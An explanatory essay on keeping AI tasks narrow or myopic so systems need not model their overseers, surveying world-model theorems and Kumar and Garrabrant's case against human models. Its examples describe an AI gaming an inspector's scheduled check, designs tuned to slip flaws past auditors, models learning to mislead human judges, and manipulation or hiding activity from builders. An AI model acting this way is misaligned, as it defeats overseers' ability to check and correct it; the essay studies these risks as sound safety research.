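# Keeping an AI's tasks narrow to limit what it knows about the world

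## The proposal and the terms it needs

A system needs to know only what its job requires. A chess program, for example, does not need geography. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm, therefore propose giving systems narrow tasks, or having them plan only a short way ahead, so that they can work with a coarse picture of the world. That picture might leave out things the builders would prefer a system not to know, above all details about its overseers, the people and automated checks that train, grade, monitor or correct it.

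The worry about overseers comes from the way people judge such systems. Take a scheduler that directs carts around a warehouse. Its trainers cannot watch every cart, so they score what they can see, such as the state of the loading bay when an inspector walks past at noon. If the scheduler has no information about the inspection, it has little way to raise its score except by keeping the bay in better order. If it has information about the inspector's rounds, it can more easily raise its score by clearing the bay at five to twelve and letting the pallets pile up afterwards, even though its work gets worse. The same information could help a system conceal a fault from the people who would otherwise correct it.

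Kumar and Garrabrant gave reasons for this kind of caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post about designs for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-level ability). They used "human models" to mean a system's models of human preferences, as well as models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour. Their advice conflicted with much of the safety research of the time. Human values are hard to specify, so many researchers hoped that a system would learn them from what people say, do and approve of, which requires modelling people.

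### States, actions and regret

Most of the later arguments use definitions that *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) states in full. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the system takes action a in state s. A small warehouse might have three states (the cart is at the depot, at the bay, or stuck in an aisle) and two actions (take the short route or the long one). From the depot, suppose the short route brings the cart to the bay in one step with probability 0.6 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.4, while the long route succeeds with probability 0.8. The full table of probabilities for this warehouse has 18 entries. The paper makes three assumptions that do not all hold in any real warehouse: the system sees the state completely, some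 sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities stay fixed.

"World model" has no settled meaning. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found two overlapping uses in the literature. Some researchers want a model mainly to interpret the present situation, while others want it to predict what comes next. Richens and colleagues take the predictive sense. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error on each entry stays below some bound ε, so a record of only where the cart is now would not qualify.

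A coarse model merges or leaves out distinctions in the environment. The three-state table is already coarse, since it treats every situation in which the cart is at the depot as the same state, whoever is on duty. If the supervisor's presence doesn't affect the odds of getting through the aisle, merging those situations doesn't make the scheduler's plans any worse. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value estimates, when planning with either one updates those estimates in the same way.

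A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, based on what it has observed and, if it takes goals, the goal it is given. The rule need not consult a table of probabilities, so "always take the short route" is a policy. Regret, written δ, measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. In the small warehouse, with the goal of having the cart at the bay after one step, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8. A policy that takes the short route succeeds with probability 0.6, so its regret is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25. A regret of 0 means optimal performance, and a regret of 1 guarantees nothing. Because regret is relative to the best policy, a scheduler with zero regret can still fail most of the time at a job where every policy does.

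A task's length has two measures, horizon and goal depth. The horizon is the span of time over which results count. A myopic system has the shortest horizon, because its trainers optimise it only for the immediate result of its next action. Goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals the system must achieve to complete a goal, so "fetch the pallet, load it on the truck, then return the cart to its charger" has depth three. A goal with low depth can still have a long horizon. For example, "get the pallet to the bay eventually" has depth one but might take forty moves. Richens and colleagues also allow either-or goals, such as fetching the pallet or summoning a human driver. To do well at these, a policy has to favour the alternative that is more likely to succeed.

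### Four ways of demanding less

Task demands are the set of goals a system must handle, the period over which its results count, the range of conditions it must cope with and the level of success it must reach. A designer can reduce any one of these without changing the others, and each reduction has a different effect on what the system needs to know.

When an AI has fewer goals, whole parts of the world become irrelevant to it. A scheduler that only moves pallets from storage to the bay doesn't need the stocktaking calendar, but it would if anyone could ask it to prepare for an audit. A shorter horizon also makes some information irrelevant, without reducing the number of goals. The scheduler might still take thousands of different orders, but if each is judged only by the next move, an inspection at noon has no bearing on a move at nine.

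Richens and colleagues distinguish a system's ability to take on new goals in a familiar environment from its ability to cope when the environment changes, a distinction that everyday talk of "general" systems tends to miss. They conclude that coping with change takes strictly more knowledge. Their reasoning concerns features of the world that vary together. For example, a crowded warehouse aisle and a slow lift may tend to occur at the same time. The transition function records how often they coincide, which is enough to plan well in the warehouse as it stands, but it almost never determines whether the lift causes the crowding or the crowding slows the lift. If someone installs a faster lift, the scheduler needs to know which is true. A system that only works in one stable setting can do without that causal knowledge.

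Lowering the success rate means accepting a larger δ, and the exact wording of the requirement matters. Richens and colleagues define a competent agent as one that keeps its regret under a bound for every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that regret be low on average over a specified spread of tasks. A scheduler that handles 95 kinds of order perfectly and fails completely at five others has a worst-case regret of 1 and an average regret of 0.05, so it performs strongly by Nayebi's definition but does not show competence by the stricter one.

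"Narrow" is therefore an imprecise word. "Keep this warehouse profitable for ten years" is a single goal, but it has a long horizon, and the system must achieve it despite whatever changes occur in that time, including a change of management. A plan to keep a system's tasks narrow means little until it specifies which demand it reduces, such as the number of goals, the length of the horizon, or the range of conditions the system must handle.

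### What it means to have a model

People who say that a system "has" a model of the warehouse, or of its inspectors, may mean that an outsider could recover the model from the system's behaviour. Before twenty trips by the short route, an outsider could ask the scheduler to commit to one of two goals, at most k jams or more than k jams, and repeat the question for each k from 0 to 20. With a jam probability of 0.4, a competent scheduler will prefer "more than k" up to k = 7 and switch to "at most k" at k = 8, and 8 out of 20 is 0.4. The outsider can thus recover the entry in the table from the scheduler's choices, without looking inside the machine. Richens and colleagues use either-or questions of this type to prove that sufficiently general agents contain world models.

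Recovery may also be partial. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much someone learns about an environment from seeing the policy that is best for one fixed reward. If every possible transition table is equally likely beforehand, this is exactly n log m bits, where (in their notation) n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. The three-state, two-action warehouse gives three bits, one yes-or-no answer per state about which route is better, while its transition function has twelve independent numbers. So an optimal policy for a single purpose reveals something about the world, but far from everything. The result covers only the amount of information, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model.

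A different claim is that the system represents the model internally. Researchers test this by fitting a probe, a small extra model trained to predict some feature of the world from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Richens and colleagues point out that when a probe finds the feature, it can be unclear whether the information was in the network, in the probe, or partly in each. Probes also tend to recover the present state of the environment rather than how it changes.

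The strongest claim is that the system uses the model to plan, meaning that it runs the model forward for each candidate action, compares the results and acts on the comparison. A researcher can gather evidence for this by altering the internal representation and checking whether the system's choices shift as though the world had changed, but this shows only that the representation guides the choice. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but leaves open whether the system plans with it.

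These claims can be true or false independently of one another. An engineer with an accurate model of the warehouse could write a list of instructions, one for each state and goal. A machine that merely looked up the list would do no planning, yet someone who questioned it at length could work out the engineer's model from its answers. Conversely, a system might learn an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its choices may then reveal little of the model, though a probe of its network might find it. This second case is the harder one for anyone hoping to keep a system ignorant of its overseers, since a scheduler could pass every behavioural test while its network held a detailed record of the inspectors' habits.

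### Required and acquired knowledge

Required knowledge is what every system must encode to meet given task demands. Acquired knowledge is what a particular trained system has learned, which may be more than the task requires. The scheduler does not need to know the supervisor's routine to get pallets moved from storage to the bay. But if its developers train it on two years of logs that include shift rotas and inspection times, and these help it predict anything else in the logs, it may well learn them.

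The proposal therefore depends on two claims. The first is that narrow tasks require little knowledge, and the second is that training gives a system little knowledge beyond what its task requires. Mathematics can settle much of the first question. The second needs experiments, and the answer depends on the system's data, architecture and training method. A narrow task can still require knowledge of the system's overseers. If pallets leave the bay only after a supervisor signs for them, the task of moving them out requires some knowledge of the supervisor.

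### From the good regulator to selection theorems

The idea that controlling something successfully requires a model of it goes back at least to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and believed their proof showed that making a model was necessary rather than optional. From this they concluded that a brain, insofar as it regulates well and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

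Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. A system produces events S, a regulator responds with events R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes are spread, is as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same system event with different actions that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely events. A regulator that uses a coin toss to choose its response to one of them gets one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Always choosing the response with the more common outcome reduces the entropy to zero. So the best regulator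 always gets the same outcome from the same event. If several actions would produce that outcome, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's event, and Conant and Ashby called such a function a model.

Under the good regulator theorem, a warehouse gate that stays locked counts as a model of the street outside. It keeps every lorry out of the aisle whatever happens in the street, so it produces one outcome with certainty. It also involves no randomness and assigns the same action to every event, which makes it a constant function of those events. Richens and colleagues reject the theorem as evidence of world models for this reason. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had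 ever seen on a piece of mathematics. He added that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, so a regulator that only copies its input would also count as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to a regulator with imperfect knowledge.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, took a different approach. They distinguished being a model (behaving like a simplified copy of something) from having a model (having internal states that stand for beliefs). They then proved, for deterministic systems, that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, but the interpretation is trivial because a doorstop has only one state, so the belief ascribed to it never changes.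 Virgo and colleagues allow for every degree between this case and that of a detective, whose beliefs shift with each clue. However, they offer no method for removing the trivial part of an interpretation, and they stress that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

Wentworth's repair is closer to the present subject, because in his version the variety of tasks does the work. In warehouse terms, the scheduler reads the night's log at six in the morning, keeps a note, later receives the day's order, and acts on the note and the order together. Wentworth lists four conditions:

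- the decisions must be optimal;
- the information must arrive in separate instalments;
- storage must be costly, so that the note is as short as optimal decisions allow;
- the orders must be varied enough that any difference in what the log implies about the warehouse changes the best response to at least one of them.

The note must then be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the states of the warehouse, given the log. Conversely, if only one kind of order ever comes, two logs that never require different actions can share a note, and the note gets shorter. This depends equally on the storage condition, because without a penalty for storing information, the scheduler could write down more than it needs.

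Later in 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme to look for more results of this kind, which he named selection theorems. He asked which sorts of agent survive a selection process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition. The relevant form here is a proof that any system reaching a stated level of performance must have a stated internal property. Such a proof can establish the minimum a system must know, but it doesn't limit what else the system may learn. What it establishes also depends on the tasks it assumes. Nayebi attributes the problem with the good regulator theorem to purely immediate goals, for which a constant policy can be good enough, and observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

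## What a narrow task leaves a system free not to know

No theorem can prove that a system must draw distinctions that make no difference to its goals, but a designer also needs to know how many distinctions a system can ignore in a given job. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, have found ways to count them, though they wanted to save resources rather than improve safety. Modeling every detail takes data, memory and computing time, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a system with limited capacity should use it to model the parts of the world that matter to its planning.

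### Judging a model by the planning it supports

To plan, a system needs some estimate of how good each state is. A function v gives each state s a number, v(s), for the reward the system can expect from there on. The Bellman update, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, improves such an estimate by looking one step ahead. It adds the reward for the next move to the average value of the states that may follow, after shrinking those later values by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a policy π the update is

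T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where E is the average over the actions a that π takes in state s and the states s′ that follow. Repeating the update brings any starting estimate closer and closer to v_π, the true value of following the policy. The transition function enters the formula only through the average over s′, and two different transition functions can have the same average.

In the three-state warehouse, suppose the scheduler's current estimate gives 10 points to the bay, 4 to the depot and 0 to a cart stuck in an aisle. Let γ be 0.9, and let the move itself earn nothing. From the depot, the short route reaches the bay with probability 0.6 and jams with probability 0.4, so the update gives 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), or 5.4. Suppose a mistaken model instead has the cart reaching the bay with probability 0.5, staying at the depot with probability 0.25 and jamming with probability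 0.25. The update gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 0), which is also 5.4. The mistaken model is therefore as good as the true one for a planner that only has to evaluate this move with this estimate.

Grimm and colleagues treat a model as a reward function together with a transition function. They call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if the Bellman update T_π v is the same under both models for every π in Π and every v in V. The two sets describe what the planner will use the model for, so an error that changes none of these updates is harmless.

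### How fast the choice of models narrows

Suppose the planner must also handle a cruder estimate that gives 10 points to the bay and nothing to any other state. The true model still yields 5.4, but the mistaken one yields 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, so the two are no longer equivalent. Under the original estimate alone, an equivalent model could put the chance of reaching the bay anywhere from one third to 0.6. If a model must match the true one on both estimates, only the true probabilities are possible for this route, because the three must also add up to one.

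Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or functions never enlarges the class of value-equivalent models, and it shrinks the class only if the additions are independent of what is already there. A new function rules out no more models if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set, and a new policy rules out no more if it only mixes, state by state, the existing policies. So five policies that each always take a different one of five actions rule out the same models as the set of all possible policies. If weighted sums of the functions can produce any assignment of values to states, and the policies cover every action, the class contains only the true model. If the designer has also restricted the candidates to a family of simpler models that excludes the true one, the class is empty.

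Take a larger warehouse with 20 states and 5 actions. Its transition function has 100 rows, one for each pairing of a state with an action. Each row contains 20 probabilities that add up to one, which leaves 19 free to vary, so a full model has 1,900 free numbers. Assume that the planner already knows the rewards. For m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that a value-equivalent model has at most

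|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

free numbers left, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 5 policies and 10 functions the bound is 20 × (100 − 50), or 1,000. With 20 functions it is 0, and the model must be exact.

| Independent functions | Bound with 5 independent policies | Bound with 1 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
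| 15 | 500 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,600 |

The bound starts at 2,000 rather than 1,900 because the formula ignores the rule that each row adds up to one. Including that rule generally lowers the bound to 900 for ten functions and to zero for 19. The true freedom can also be much smaller than the bound, because probabilities can't be negative. For example, if the short route always reaches the bay, and the bay has a higher value than any other state, then one function determines the whole row, because any other probabilities would lower the average.

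The free numbers disappear gradually as functions are added, with no threshold between jobs that need almost no knowledge and jobs that need a full model. With five policies, each new function removes up to 100 free numbers, and the tenth removes no more than the first. This is mildly encouraging for a designer, because a few extra duties don't require the system to have a full model, but each independent one does reduce what it can leave unknown.

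A single job can still call for many functions. A planner starts with a rough estimate and updates it repeatedly, producing a long series of functions, and the model has to be right for all of them to produce the same plan as the true model. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model meets this requirement if it is equivalent for a family of functions that the updates never leave. They also construct an environment in which the estimates fall into a space of only k dimensions and stay there. If k were 3 in the larger warehouse, the bound on the remaining freedom would be 1,700. They concede that designers usually can't identify such a family beforehand, though in some cases it may emerge as the system learns. So whether a job is narrow in this sense depends on the spread of its value estimates, which may not be clear from the job's wording.

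### Why a system would leave anything out

The true model belongs to every value-equivalent class, however small the sets of policies and functions that define the class. A scheduler with a perfect model of the warehouse, including the supervisor, therefore meets the criterion as well as one that knows the bare minimum. Value equivalence allows a system to be ignorant, but any pressure towards ignorance has to come from something else, such as a limit on the model's size.

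Under such a limit, the training objective determines what the model leaves out. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the model that gives the highest probability to the transitions in the data, whether or not they are useful to the planner. Suppose a stuck cart that tries the short route reaches the bay with probability 0.4 and returns to the depot with probability 0.6. The model has room for only one number per row, the chance that the cart stays where it is, and must split the rest evenly between the other two states. Maximum likelihood correctly sets the chance of staying to 0, but this puts the chance of reaching the bay at 0.5. If only the bay has value, it is better to set the chance of staying to 0.2, which is false but gives the bay its correct probability of 0.4. Grimm and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent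 model even when one is available.

They also compared the two objectives on three test problems: moving through a grid of four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In each, they gathered experience by acting at random, trained a model of limited capacity with one of the objectives, used a planner to find a policy from the model, and scored that policy in the real environment. The models trained for value equivalence did better throughout, and by the widest margin when capacity was most limited. The problems are tiny, and the researchers chose the sets of functions themselves. Still, the results are evidence that a fuller picture of the world doesn't always help, because when a model can't hold everything, accuracy about irrelevant things uses capacity it needs for relevant ones.

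### One reward, every policy

The collapse to the true model depends on requiring the planner to handle every possible function of the state, including functions that no planner with the warehouse's real rewards would ever compute. One of these gives 10 points to every state in which the supervisor is on duty and 0 to the others. A model can get the update right for that function only if it gives the correct probability that the supervisor will be on duty after the next move.

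Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, dropped this requirement. They considered models that agree with the environment after k updates instead of one, and then let k grow without limit. Repeated updates converge on v_π from any starting estimate, so the choice of starting functions no longer matters. Under the resulting simpler condition, a model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it assigns each of them the same value function as the environment does. The reward and the policies now together determine which features of the world the model must capture.

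Under this condition, several models can remain adequate even when the set contains every possible policy. Suppose each job in the warehouse ends with the cart on charger A or charger B, after which there is no further reward. Both chargers then have a value of zero under every policy. A model can assign a probability of 0.9 to ending on charger A when the true probability is 0.2 and still compute the correct value for every policy, as long as its probabilities for the two chargers add up to the right total. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. They suggest that MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and video games, learns its models in roughly this way.

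The supervisor is a more complicated case. Grimm and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence allows strictly more models than the original version when the state has a part that never affects the value of any policy in the set. Suppose that whether the supervisor is on duty has no effect on the routes or the reward. For policies that ignore the supervisor, a model can then treat the shifts in any way, such as having the supervisor arrive and leave at random every minute or stay on duty permanently. But a policy can also use the supervisor as a signal, for instance by taking the short route only when nobody is on duty. The value of that policy depends on how long the supervisor stays away, so a model with the wrong shifts will get that value wrong. The set of all policies includes this one, so a model that must get every policy's value right can't leave out the shifts.

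This exception does not harm the scheduler's work. The best action from any position is the same whoever is on duty, so a planner whose model is accurate about the carts and wrong only about the shifts still finds it. The model's errors affect only policies that respond to the shifts, and none of those can beat the best policy that ignores the shifts.

The model can therefore leave out the supervisor because the reward is fixed, not because the system's behaviour is limited. Restricting the system to a few policies does leave some numbers open, as the last column of the table shows, but not the ones that would let the model omit the supervisor. With one policy and all 20 functions, as many as 1,600 numbers can stay open, and all of them concern actions the policy never takes. For the actions it does take, the model must be exact, down to the supervisor's movements if the state records them.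 Restriction can also make the planner miss the best policy. Grimm and colleagues point out that if a model is right about every deterministic policy except one, that one may be the only optimal policy, and the planner may then pass it over. A fixed reward avoids this problem because the scheduler can consider every route through the building. It needs no information about shifts, provided that shifts don't affect the carts or the score.

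That proviso can fail even if no one touches the carts. If the trainers award points for the state of the bay when an inspector walks past, the inspector's position affects the value of nearly every policy, so an adequate model has to include it. The job is still to move pallets, but the scoring rule changes what the scheduler needs to know.

### The information in one optimal policy

Counting free numbers shows how much an adequate model may get wrong. Harwood and colleagues instead measured the information that a system must carry if it acts optimally for one reward. They found that this is n log m bits for n states and m actions, which in the larger warehouse is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. For comparison, recording one yes-or-no fact about each of the 1,900 free numbers in the transition function would take 1,900 bits.

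The proof rests on a symmetry between policies. A policy is a fixed choice of one action in each state, so the larger warehouse has 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Any two of them can be called the red policy and the blue policy. If the red policy is optimal in some environment, then swapping the transition probabilities of the two policies' actions in every state where they differ produces an environment in which the blue policy moves the cart exactly as the red policy did before. The blue policy is therefore optimal in the new environment. A second swap restores the original environment, and swapping doesn't stretch or compress the space of possible environments, so the environments that favour the red policy take up exactly as much of that space as those that favour the blue one.

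Ties could spoil this argument, since two policies might both be optimal in a large share of environments. Harwood and colleagues rule this out. The difference between two policies' rewards is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because they can construct an environment in which one policy earns more reward than the other. Ties are therefore negligible, and the 95 trillion policies divide the space of environments into 95 trillion equal parts. An observer who learns which policy is optimal learns which part contains the true environment, and so gains log₂ 5²⁰ bits of information.

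This calculation assumes a uniform prior, under which every transition function is equally likely. The exact figure also holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. For all other priors, n log m is an upper limit on the average information gained. For example, if there are two routes and an observer already believes that the long one is better in 90 per cent of states, seeing which route a policy chooses gives the observer about 0.47 bits per state on average, instead of one bit.

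The ceiling also gives a rough estimate of how much more information a system's policies can carry when its job widens. If a system acts optimally for ten separate rewards, with a fixed policy for each, the ten policies together can carry at most ten times as much information as one, or about 464 bits in the larger warehouse. They carry less when the rewards overlap. This count, like the count of free numbers, rises gradually as the job grows.

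Shortening the horizon doesn't reduce the amount of information by this measure. Harwood and colleagues obtain n log m for discounted rewards over an endless future, for average reward over time and for the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, even a single step, as long as the system might start in any state. A policy is a list of one choice per state, and the list is the same length however far ahead the system looks. The horizon does change what the information is about. A one-step choice depends only on where the next move leads, while a choice by a system that plans far ahead depends on what happens after many moves. A shorter horizon can therefore keep out facts about distant events.

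Under the uniform prior, the chance that the supervisor's presence makes exactly no difference to the carts is zero, because many probabilities would have to match perfectly. So if a designer doubles the list of states by recording whether the supervisor is on duty, the formula's result also doubles, from about 46 bits to 93, as though every distinction in the list mattered. But when the designer knows that shifts don't affect the carts, the best choice of route is the same in both halves of the list, and the second half adds no information. The figure of 46 bits is therefore the information in the policy for a given list of states, and it depends heavily on what the designer puts on that list.

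Harwood and colleagues' result applies only to policies that are optimal, deterministic and without memory, and to systems that see the state completely. They leave open what a nearly optimal policy would show. They also note that their framework excludes goals that demand a precise sequence of actions and states, because a reward that depends only on states cannot express them.

### Systems that look one step ahead

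The main theorem of Richens and colleagues covers policies competent at goals of depth greater than one. For goals of depth one it gives only a trivial bound, either because myopic systems can do without a world model or because the theorem is too weak to show that they need one. Richens and colleagues settled the question with a separate proof.

Richens and colleagues consider every goal of the form "the next state must be one of these". The larger warehouse has 20 starting states and just over a million possible sets of target states, so a complete myopic policy covers about 21 million pairs of starting state and target set. For each pair, it picks the action most likely to land in the set. They prove that even if the policy always picks the best action, nobody can use it to narrow down any transition probability. The chance that a given action leads to a given state could be anything from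 0 to 1.

To act optimally, a myopic system needs only a record of the best action for each starting state and target set. Suppose all actions in an environment have the same effects, so that the short route and the long route lead to the same places equally often. Every action is then tied for best on every question, so any record of best actions is correct. This holds whatever the shared probabilities are, so for any record and any probability between 0 and 1, some environment fits both.

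Either-or goals expose transition probabilities in longer tasks, but not in one-step tasks. "Reach the bay next, or reach the depot next" is just the one-step goal of landing in a larger set. To extract a probability, an observer has to make the system compare different outcomes of the same action over repeated attempts, as in the question about twenty trips by the short route. One-step goals only make it compare different actions against the same target.

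A policy can carry information about probabilities without bounding any of them. This is why Harwood and colleagues can find that an optimal one-step policy for a single reward carries 46 bits about the larger warehouse, while Richens and colleagues find that a policy covering every one-step goal gives no bound on any probability. Suppose the scheduler, asked to get a cart from the depot to the bay in one move, picks the long route. The observer learns that the long route is at least as likely to succeed as the short one. If each chance of success could have been any number from 0 to 1, with all pairs equally likely, this rules out half the pairs and gives exactly one bit of information. The remaining pairs include 0.02 for the long route and 0.01 for the short one, as well as 0.99 and 0.98. The observer's average estimate for the long route rises from one half to two thirds, but each route,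 taken alone, could still have any chance of success from 0 to 1.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ties used in the proof, which have no chance of occurring under Harwood and colleagues' uniform prior. In the true warehouse, the short route reaches the bay with probability 0.6 and the long route with probability 0.8. We can construct another warehouse where, 99 times in 100, the cart follows odds that are the same for every route, and otherwise behaves as in the true warehouse. If those shared odds give a 0.1 chance of reaching the bay, the short route succeeds with probability 0.105 and the long route with 0.107. If they give a 0.9 chance, the figures are 0.897 and 0.899. The long route stays ahead in both cases, and the ranking of actions is preserved for every starting state and every target set, because the shared odds contribute the same amount to each action's chance of success.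 So even an observer who knew there were no ties couldn't tell a warehouse where the cart can usually reach the bay from one where it rarely can.

Richens and colleagues conclude that a myopic agent doesn't need to learn a world model. This is the strongest formal support for the proposal to keep systems short-sighted, but it applies only to world models in the predictive sense. A perfect myopic policy can still contain a lot of comparative knowledge, because its answers for a million target sets show in detail how one action's effects differ from another's.

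A system can choose the best action by knowing how its options compare, without knowing how likely each is to succeed. Suppose the warehouse's list of states records where the supervisor is, and the scheduler can meet any one-step goal it is given. If told to have the supervisor out of the aisle by the next move, it will pick the action most likely to achieve that, but its choice won't show whether the action works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. A scheduler with a single one-step reward for moving carts towards the bay has only 20 choices to make, one for each state, and if the supervisor has no effect on the carts, none of those choices needs to take the supervisor into account.

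## The safety case for AI that does not model people

The scheduler can ignore the supervisor without doing its job any worse, as long as shifts affect neither the carts nor the score. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that builders should want this kind of ignorance in far more capable systems, because people can check a system's work more reliably when it knows little about them. They didn't claim their case was decisive, but they wanted more research on designs without human models, alongside the many designs that use them.

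### Checks that a system cannot anticipate

The main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders have tried to make it safe but aren't certain they succeeded, so they first run it in isolation on data for an invented city, then for stranger invented cities. Each time it produces a design that looks sensible, with supporting arguments and measurements. The builders must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build the result.

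Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, it can hardly have aimed to please the builders, so an attractive design is good evidence that it understands transit. If it does, it may have chosen the design partly because they would approve of it. The builders can test the design only by their own judgement, and the system has in effect already tested it against a model of that judgement.

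Suppose two systems have the same knowledge of transit, and each proposes 100 designs, of which 60 are good. Auditors approve 54 of the good designs from each system. The system without a human model has no information about which flaws auditors tend to notice, and they approve only 8 of its 40 bad designs, so 54 of its 62 approved designs (87 per cent) are good. The system with a human model avoids the flaws that auditors look for, and they approve 32 of its bad designs, so only 54 of its 86 approved designs (63 per cent) are good.

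The loss comes from higher mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, meaning that each can be predicted better from the other. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to an exam, where a score is a fair guide to what a student knows if the student has studied the subject, but a student who has only practised on past papers may score well and know little.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the builders reject a flawed design and adjust the system until it produces an acceptable one, they may accept a design whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure toward hidden flaws much weaker than in a system that models its auditors, because the builders apply it only once per audit, while such a system can test every candidate design on its model of the auditors. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated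 the idea with Garrabrant in 2021, doubted that an audit could be fully independent, since a system whose work satisfies human preferences must contain some information about them.

Later research supports part of the argument. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which language models learned to mislead people when optimised for human feedback. It also cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that such training can lead a system to make its performance look better than it is when human judges see only part of what happens. Language models learn from human writing, so the experiments show what can happen when a system has plenty of information about people. They don't measure how much more honest an equally able system would be without that information.

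### Mistakes, threats and simulated people

A team with a correct theory of safe AI may still make an ordinary programming error. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want safety to extend to every system that closely resembles the intended design. Suppose an error reverses the sign of a system's objective, so that it minimises what it should maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would use its detailed knowledge of those preferences to frustrate them. Shah was unconvinced. He thought the error could be very bad only if builders wrote a fixed objective into a general-purpose optimiser and could never correct it, and he doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

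He did accept their argument about manipulation. A good psychological model would help a system predict its overseers' likely mistakes, the loopholes they will overlook and their reactions to what it does. The system could use this to break into computers that its builders believed secure, hide its activity, or influence the builders directly. A system needs largely the same knowledge to serve people well as to manipulate them, so a small fault could turn service into manipulation.

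A hostile party could also exploit a system's knowledge of human values. If the system accurately represents what people care about and tries to protect it, the hostile party can coerce the system by threatening those things. Shah replied that this danger arises only for a system that shares people's goals, and that he would much rather have such a system, even if it is vulnerable to threats, than one that doesn't share them.

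Kumar and Garrabrant have two further worries, which depend on the stronger claim that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something like a human. The first is that a detailed enough model of a person in pain might itself suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of morally significant beings inside a computation "mind crime". The second is that a simulation could produce unexpected agents. To predict what a planner will do, a system may have to search for good plans itself, and the search may create a subsystem with its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this second risk only slightly. The arguments about audits and manipulation are more convincing because they require only that a system can predict people well enough to use the predictions.

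### A list of permitted minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed restricting which minds a system may model and how closely. Arbital's online reference article *Behaviorist genie* describes the proposal. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviourist genie may model minds only with an approved class of models, and in no more detail than that class allows. The restriction covers people, other AIs and, to some extent, the system itself.

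The permitted models must be crude enough that none of them could be a conscious person. Arbital suggests a possible exception for the programmers. The system might model some of their intentions better, but not well enough to manipulate them. A warehouse scheduler built this way might record that the supervisor is at the gate from eight until noon, but not what she believes about the carts.

Preventing an AI from modelling minds in detail is meant to avoid mind crime, both in its models of people and in its own internal processes, and to stop it from manipulating its programmers. It is also meant to keep the AI from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, in case its guesses about what they want influence its decisions. An AI that can't reason closely about minds should also find it somewhat harder to improve its own. It could still be extremely good with material objects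 and technology, which would be enough for some achievements that change the world's situation. Arbital presents this combination of safety and ability as the proposal's main attraction, since most restrictions that make an AI safer also make it too weak to matter.

The proposal leaves most of the wider safety problem unsolved, including how to make a system accept correction. It also needs a reliable way to detect when the system starts to model a person, even indirectly, by modeling something that people partly affect. In a warehouse that could be almost anything, since a pallet may be late because a driver overslept, or an aisle may be blocked because someone left a ladder there. Builders would need a test that never approves a computation that might be a person but approves enough others for the system to work. The restriction would also have to survive any changes the system makes to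 itself.

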